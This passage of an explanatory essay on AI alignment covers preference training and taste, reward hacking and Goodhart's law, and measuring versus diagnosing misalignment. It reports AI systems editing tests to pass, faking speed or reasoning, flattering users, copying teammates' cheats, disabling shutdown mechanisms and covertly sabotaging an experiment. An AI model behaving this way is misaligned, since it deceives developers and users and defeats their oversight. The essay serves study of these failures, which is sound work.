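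Experiments with fiction suggest that both explanations are partly right. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared short passages by AI models with passages by writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, general readers preferred the AI's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82, where 1 means no preference. MFA-trained readers did not share that preference. After developers trained the models further on one author's complete works, both groups favoured the AI's writing. The estimated probability of preferring it was 0.58 for MFA-trained readers and 0.70 for general readers.

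*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar change and suggests that the extra training removed the clichés and ornate language that experts had used to recognise AI prose. This fits the idea that the models already had much of the skill but applied it to the wrong style. But training on an author's complete works also teaches a model a good deal about writing, so the result doesn't rule out that the models lacked skill beforehand.

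### The average rating and the practised critic

If taste is part of the alignment target, someone has to decide whose taste to use. David Hume thought some judgements of taste are better than others, although he denied that beauty is a real property of things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he considered the view that nobody's taste can be wrong, since a feeling of pleasure is real whatever causes it. He thought people abandon this view when two works differ enough in quality. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who claimed a molehill was as high as Teneriffe.

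Hume's standard was the "joint verdict" of good critics, who have good sense and delicate perception, are practised in judging art, have compared many works, and have put aside their prejudices. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

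Preference training approximates the average rating rather than the joint verdict of such critics. A reward model learns how often raters choose one answer over another, and a careless choice counts as much as a careful one. Hume warned that a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses our judgement on a first reading, and that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a similar problem among paid raters, who may rely on superficial features when short of time.

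Hume expected good critics to disagree about some things. A reader's favourite might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and none of these preferences is a mistake. So even a perfect panel of critics wouldn't settle every question of taste.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, which means that they favour familiar text even when it is no better. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and used a model fresh from pretraining to estimate how typical each answer was. The more typical answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. They represent the reward as

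$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability of giving it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which doesn't affect the result.) Their estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality. Some of this may not be bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical.

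With this reward, the best policy for RLHF is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

$\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and training just raises each original probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales. Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

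Suppose that four metaphors for time are equally good, and that $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Time is a... | Original model | Slight bias ($\alpha = 0.2$) | Stronger bias ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 64% | 84% |
| Thief | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| Weaver | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Glacier | 10% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Raters choose river over glacier | – | 57% | 67% |

With the slight bias, raters choose the river over the glacier only 57 per cent of the time, but the trained model uses the river 64 times as often as the glacier. Two people who ask for a metaphor would get the same one 49 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality and reward on different scales from these, so their estimates of $\alpha$ don't apply directly to this example.

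Typicality bias probably isn't the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from one family of models, the original model scored 45 per cent. The score fell to 21 per cent after training on example answers and to 11 per cent after training on preferences, so the larger drop came before the model had learned from any comparisons. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which variety instead survived the first stage and fell in the second. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models end up more varied than the text they are supposed to match. The formula shows how a small bias could have a large effect, but how large it is in a particular chatbot depends on the rest of its training.

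### How alike are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied this with 100 open-ended questions based on real users' requests. They had 25 models answer each question 50 times and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

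In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same question are bound to look alike. Jiang and colleagues took their reference score from answers to unrelated questions, which share almost nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also give similar answers.

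They confirmed that the river dominates, appearing in 80.5 per cent of answers from 15 newer models and 90.2 per cent of a set of answers from the original study. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The models do seem to repeat themselves, though probably less than the most famous example suggests.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item, to see how reward models handle differences in taste. The models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer or rated the alternatives about equally. Part of this is unavoidable, since there is less to track when the ratings are close together. It still matters for training, because if a reward model scores two equally good poems differently, the chatbot learns to favour one of them.

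### When someone asks for an ugly picture

Developers also use reward models to train image generators, and we can test whether these reward models favour general taste over an explicit request. Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary image captions and had an AI model rewrite them to ask for qualities classed as bad in rating guidelines, such as poor lighting or a gloomy mood. They generated one picture from each version, then gave reward models both pictures with the rewritten request. The AI model that rewrote the captions also judged which picture fitted the request better, and its judgements agreed closely with people's.

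BLIP, a model that matches images to text and has no preference training, chose correctly 97 per cent of the time. The reward model HPSv3 was correct 38 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Other reward models did much better, including PickScore at 85 per cent, so preference training doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. In another test, given a request for an angry face, HPSv3 chose the angry face over a happy one only 19 per cent of the time. It scored Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while typical polished AI images score between 10 and 15.

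If a user asks for a gloomy picture and a generator trained on such scores makes a cheerful one, it has failed to follow the instruction, and we can call that misalignment without a theory of taste. Taste becomes the issue when the user hasn't specified a style and the generator has to choose one.

Even then, raters may not be judging what they think they are. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, they tended to rank the more attractive face higher. The effect weakened but persisted when they were told to judge image quality instead of aesthetic preference. When Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation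 with the score in four of the five preference-trained reward models they tested. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender also predict such scores, in a pattern that favours the dominant groups.

### Remedies and what they assume about taste

One remedy is to combine several reward models, on the assumption that their errors differ and will partly cancel out. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that one model gave higher scores to bright, crowded, vivid images, and that combining it with others gave more balanced results. Averaging won't remove a bias that most of the models share, such as the one towards attractive faces. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds separate checks for known faults, such as garbled text that nobody requested. This works for faults that someone can describe in advance. A cliché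 is harder to catch this way, because a line may look fine until we see how many other poems contain it.

Personalisation means learning each user's taste separately. It suits the differences in taste that Hume considered blameless, but it assumes that a person's current taste is the right guide. A system that learned a reader's taste at twenty might still recommend Ovid when he was ready for Horace. It could also misjudge the birthday poem by following the taste of the daughter, who is the user, when the poem has to please her father.

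Expert raters are closer to Hume's standard. He admitted that it is hard to tell real critics from pretenders, but thought this was a question of fact that people could argue about with evidence. HPSv3 took a similar approach. According to Guo and colleagues, its raters had to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time, and training used only pairs of images on which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. The second filter discards the cases where taste differs. It would probably have excluded the verdicts of the two wine tasters, who were both right even though they disagreed with each other and with the crowd.

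Replacing the experts with AI judges has its own problems. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through training. The models' stories became more predictable, but as judges the models showed little sign of a growing preference for predictable stories. They did become unreliable when asked which story was more creative. One preferred a story with its words shuffled to the original 87 per cent of the time.

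That result also shows the risk of rewarding novelty alone, since scrambled text is novel too. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training methods that avoid this by keeping rare answers only if they are also good, or by rewarding both usefulness and surprise. These methods still need someone to judge which rare answers are good.

Users can also get more variety without retraining the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer, its creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by their measure. Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding the probabilities did no better overall than requesting a long list. The method depends on the model already being able to produce good unusual answers and the user being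 able to recognise them. The daughter knows her father's sense of humour better than any panel of raters, so she is well placed to choose among five poems if at least one is good.

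## How does optimising for easily graded answers produce misaligned ones?

The daughter can choose well among five poems because she judges each one by what she wants, which is for her father to enjoy it. A developer who trains a model on hundreds of thousands of answers can't ask her about each one. The developer has to replace the question that matters, which is hard to grade, with one that is easy to grade, such as which of two poems a paid rater prefers on a quick reading. For a billing program, the developer checks whether the tests pass instead of whether the program bills customers correctly.

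These substitutes are sensible, since programs that pass their tests are more likely to be correct than those that fail. But training reinforces whatever scores well, so if some answers score well without being good, a long enough search for high scores will probably find them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a training or test signal without doing what the developers wanted the signal to measure.

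### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

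David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

| Variant | Why the proxy and the goal come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy includes noise, so the top scores are partly luck | A rater in a good mood scores a poem too highly |
| Extremal | The two go together in the usual range but not at the extremes | Longer answers are better up to a page, but not at ten pages |
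| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, although the two are correlated | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding doesn't make an answer informative |
| Adversarial | Somebody, or some system, games the proxy | A coding assistant edits the tests to expect the wrong totals |

Only adversarial Goodhart involves gaming. A model can go wrong through luck, extreme values or padding without any information about how it is graded.

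### The best of a thousand poems

Suppose a model writes 1,000 poems and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, the simplest form of optimisation. Let each poem's score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is an error. $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The winning poem then scores about 4.6 on average. Its true quality follows from a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which for this case is

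$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The two variances are equal, so only half of the winner's apparent excess is real. Its true quality is about 2.3, and the rest of its score is luck. That is still better than a poem picked at random, which would have a quality of 0 on average, but selecting on true quality would have found a poem with a quality of 3.2.

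With normal errors, choosing from more poems always helps, even though the disappointment also grows. The outcome is different if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. The last column below shows what happens when the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1.

| Poems to choose from | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true quality, normal errors | Winner's true quality, heavy-tailed errors |
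|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the largest error among 1,000 poems is typically above 30, while hardly any poem has a true quality above 3. The highest-scoring poem is therefore nearly always the one with the largest error, and its quality is close to that of a poem picked at random. Choosing from more poems makes this worse, because the largest error tends to grow.

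Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for independent errors whose tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality. They also show that RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, can fail as a safeguard. If errors are heavy-tailed, a model can give a vastly overrated answer on rare occasions and otherwise behave as before. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high with almost no penalty and no gain in quality.

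Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are light-tailed too. The reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. Other kinds of grader may be worse. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the timing of a program so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast, which would outscore every honest improvement if the grader measured speed.

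### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Measuring how true quality changes during optimisation would be very expensive with human judges, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those judgements. They then optimised answers against the proxies and checked how the gold model scored the results.

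The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score under best-of-n sampling was close to

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ represents the damage from over-optimisation. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\beta \log d$ in place of $\beta d$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit alone.

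"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall. A KL penalty didn't improve the best gold score at a given distance from the initial model, and in these experiments it worked much like stopping the training early. The gold model stands in for human raters, so the curves leave out the errors that real raters make.

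Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be safe however hard a system optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward unhackable if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would get 2 points from those rooms and only 1 from the attic. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, this kind of reversal can't happen, provided the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean.

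But suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, which is worth 1 point to both the proxy and the owner. Another cleans the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten, which scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every such random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. They acknowledge that this standard is very strict. If a proxy fails it, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, but training may not find that change.

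Later work has made both results more practical. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes while cars drive normally. A system is reward hacking if it optimises speed and makes commutes longer than they were with human drivers. This definition requires actual harm compared with a sensible baseline, so it doesn't count every imperfect proxy as a failure.

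*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that don't use a reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

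$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing more to gain from the data and risks exploiting errors. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings. Either way, progress is slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

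### Guessing

Some proxies reward the wrong answer even without extreme optimisation. Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses gets about 10 points and makes about 90 false statements, while an honest model that says "I don't know" gets 0 points.

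Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination survives training because tests punish models for saying they are unsure. Some errors arise earlier, in pretraining, because a model can't infer an arbitrary fact from a pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. When they asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Later training could teach models to say when they are unsure, but developers want high scores on those tests.

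A penalty for wrong answers reverses the incentive. If an error costs $c$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses points. If a guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right, "I don't know" is the better answer whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than one-ninth of a point. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

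Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main tests are scored instead of adding new tests for hallucination, because a few extra tests would have little influence on developers while the popular ones still rewarded guessing. This seems right, but no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since a wrong guess does far more harm in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz. A penalty also works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. This may be possible, since Kalai and colleagues cite work that found signals of accuracy and uncertainty in models' internal activity. If the penalty is too high, though, the model will avoid losing points by answering "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

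### Pleasing the user

Asking whether the user liked an answer is also an easy way to grade it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

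OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports its second, more specific explanation. The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the changes weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal. OpenAI said the buttons are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, because people may press it for an answer that helped them or for one that told them they were right.

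This is the company's own account, and comparing training runs with and without the new signal would provide stronger evidence. But the account fits how the problem got past OpenAI's checks. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company's pre-release tests missed the sycophancy and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. The thumbs ratings and the A/B tests both measured immediate approval, so the tests could hardly reveal a problem with the ratings. The testers were judging something else, and their doubts were probably the best evidence available.

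OpenAI responded by changing its training techniques and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also planned stronger safeguards for honesty.

### Passing the check

Coding agents offer the clearest cases of reward hacking, because a program can check their work automatically. ICLR Blogposts describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a file of tests so that they would all pass. During early training of DeepSeek's R1, a simple rule checked whether the model had written out its reasoning, and the model sometimes satisfied the rule with a placeholder such as "thinking process here".

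*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, collects more recent cases. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a well-known set of programming tasks. The auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A high score on those tasks would therefore be weak evidence of how well the model can program.

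The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. Cheating methods have become more sophisticated, however, and models may cheat more severely when they get stuck.

Training can also teach a model to pursue scores in general. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that could see a running score. The models then pursued the displayed score on new kinds of task, at the expense of the task itself. In another experiment that Rogero describes, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting beliefs about what its users wanted and what a grading program would reward. The model favoured what the program would reward, and did so more strongly as training progressed.

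### Cheating that spreads

Agents often work in teams and read one another's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent whose program passed the faulty test had therefore probably cheated, and AI readers checked the suspicious programs.

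Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't receive it.

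When agents saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of them cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer didn't stop the spread. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

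Agents may copy a recorded cheat because they take its label as permission, or simply because they see a method that works. Both reasons seem to matter, since agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labelled as accepted, but most still copied it when it was labelled as rejected. The reason affects whether we call the copying misalignment in the strict sense. An agent that took the label as permission may have believed the cheat was acceptable, but an agent that copied a rejected cheat had little basis for believing that.

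These rates don't apply to every model or task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of 100 agents working on mathematical problems with an automatic proof checker. One agent found a gap in the checker. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones, and the team soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. However, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that it is unclear how strongly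 cheating spreads this way in real incidents. In one case, agents would probably have found the message board where others shared exploits only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Are automatic checks better than approval?

One could reply that these cases are an argument for better automatic checks. Flattery, fatigue and hurry can affect a human grader but not a test suite. If an agent finds a gap in the tests, developers can close it and recheck every earlier answer. People are also easy to fool. Rogero mentions a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which made the human judge think it had succeeded. A sensor on the ball would have detected the failure immediately.

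The reply is right about tasks where we can state exactly what counts as success. Adding up an invoice is a better check than asking whether the customer likes it. But an automatic check covers only what somebody thought to include, and an agent that finds a gap can exploit it every time. The fraudulent proofs passed a checker far more rigorous than most test suites, whereas a mathematician would at least have been suspicious of 34 sudden solutions to open problems. Automatic checks and human judgement therefore work best together, provided they measure different things, which the thumbs ratings and A/B tests did not.

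### Which remedies have measured effects?

The easiest remedy is to ask for honest work. In 2025, METR added various requests to a prompt that had led to reward hacking in 80 per cent of attempts, and Rogero reproduces the results. Vaid tested changes to what agents see about one another's work.

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says "Please do not reward hack" (METR) | 80% | 70% |
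| Prompt asks for methods the task's designer likely intended (METR) | 80% | 95% |
| Record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance (Vaid) | 96% | 68% |
| Record admits that the test is faulty, gpt-4.1 (Vaid) | 86% | 44% |
| Record admits that the test is faulty, gpt-5.6-luna (Vaid) | 95% | 81% |
| One honest agent posts a warning about an unlabelled cheat (Vaid) | 76% | 15% |
| Two honest agents post warnings about an unlabelled cheat (Vaid) | 76% | 3% |

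The differences between METR's prompts may be noise, but no prompt brought the rate of cheating close to zero. Early warnings from other agents worked much better. Once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Other remedies change the training. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model learns about the new kinds of answer it gives. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that this would help, but they did not test the prediction.

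Penalising plans to cheat in a model's chain of thought can reduce cheating, but as mentioned earlier, the model may learn to conceal its plans. Rogero describes a more promising method called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Anthropic had found that models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, but a model that has permission can exploit a faulty test without learning to disobey. The method worked better than ordinary RLHF, which removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from complex tasks. Researchers don't fully understand why it works, and later work has found gaps in it.

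Rogero reports broad agreement that tests with fewer loopholes reduce reward hacking. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, although the experiments did not try this. But once developers use the results of hidden tests to choose between models, those tests become targets too.

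## How does measuring alignment differ from diagnosing misalignment?

A hidden test can show that a coding assistant cheated, but not why. Someone choosing between two assistants may only need to know how often each one cheats, but repairing an assistant requires knowing the reason.

Measuring alignment means estimating how often, or how far, a system departs from a target in a defined set of situations. The resulting rate or score depends on what is counted as well as on the system. For example, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* leaves out failures in work that an agent began on its own initiative, so including them could give a higher rate for the same sessions.

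Diagnosing misalignment means explaining one departure from aligned behaviour, including whether the system knew that its principal would object. For example, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains a single security incident as "motivated reasoning".

| | Measuring alignment | Diagnosing misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does the system depart from the target in these situations? | Why did it depart from the target this time? |
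| Evidence | Many scored runs | The record of one case, and reruns with something changed |
| Typical error | Testing situations unlike those the system will meet in use | Taking a mistake for a knowing departure, or the reverse |
| Decision it supports | Whether to release a system, or which of two to choose | What to repair, and how serious the response should be |

Even an accurate rate is little help in explaining a single case. Suppose an assistant edits tests in 5 of 100 jobs without a deadline and in 10 of 100 similar jobs with one. Leaving chance aside, the deadline caused at least five of the ten edits. It may have caused all ten, if it also prevented five edits that would have happened without it. The probability that the deadline caused any one of those ten edits is therefore between 50 and 100 per cent. Courts have the same difficulty with medical evidence. *The Probability of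 Causation* (2017) explains that epidemiologists can testify about groups, while the court wants to know what made one person ill.

### Two assistants with the same failure rate

Suppose that in 5 per cent of jobs, each of two coding assistants edits tests it should have left alone. The first interprets "get the tests to pass" as permission to update any test that looks out of date. The second correctly predicts that the developer would object, but edits the tests anyway when the code is hard to fix.

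Telling the first assistant never to change a test without asking would probably solve the problem. The same instruction may do little for the second, which already knew the developer would object. Its maker would have to train it differently and, in the meantime, check its work in ways it can't tamper with.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post on investigating models, applies the same reasoning to a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter. The post also describes a real case in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish some maths problems, despite instructions to allow shutdown. Investigators found that the models were confused about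 which instruction took priority, though their behaviour had looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions said that shutdown took priority.

Equal failure rates can also hide a difference in consistency. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into a systematic part and an incoherent part. One assistant might fail every time on the same five jobs out of 100, while another fails unpredictably on one attempt in 20 at any job. Separating these kinds of error helps narrow down the cause, but it wouldn't distinguish the two assistants described earlier, since a misreading can be just as systematic as a deliberate shortcut.

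### What one failure proves

One confirmed case of an assistant editing tests to hide a fault refutes the claim that it never does this. No finite run of good behaviour can prove the claim, because the next job may differ from all the previous ones. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made much the same point about testing programs. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he allowed an exception for programs with so few possible inputs that someone can try them all, which nobody can do with a coding assistant.

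If a model edits a test, that is enough to refute the claim that it never edits tests. The same edit refutes the broader claim that the model never knowingly acts against the user only if a diagnosis shows that the model knew it was doing so.

A record with no failures still helps us estimate how high the failure rate could be. An assistant that fails in 1 per cent of jobs would get through 299 independent jobs without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$), so after 299 clean jobs we can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a shortcut that drug-safety specialists use, called the rule of three. If none of $n$ patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit for its rate is about $3/n$, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000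 would therefore take about 30,000 clean runs.

When the claim is about a rate, a test that finds no failures can be stronger evidence than one that finds a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses about a model's rate of harmful answers, where one rate is twice the other. The figures below are for a test with 520 prompts.

| Hypotheses | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
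|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | Odds of the lower rate rise 14-fold | Odds of the lower rate rise 7-fold |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | Odds of the lower rate rise 1.3-fold | Odds of the higher rate rise 1.5-fold |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | Odds barely change | Odds of the higher rate nearly double |

In the first row, even a failure favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1 per cent rate should have failed about five times. For rare harms, a single failure is much more informative than a clean record, which provides almost no information. This is a good reason to investigate one instance of catastrophic behaviour even if thousands of other runs went well.

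These calculations assume that the trials are independent, and they apply only to the kinds of situation tested. In its account of several security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and could not be solved within its scope.

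Small samples are a more ordinary problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put each of 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one. The other ten models never acted covertly in 20 runs each, but a model that does so 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of that result. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these results, partly because they developed the scenario by searching for failures in a few models.

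### Why a collection of failures gives no rate

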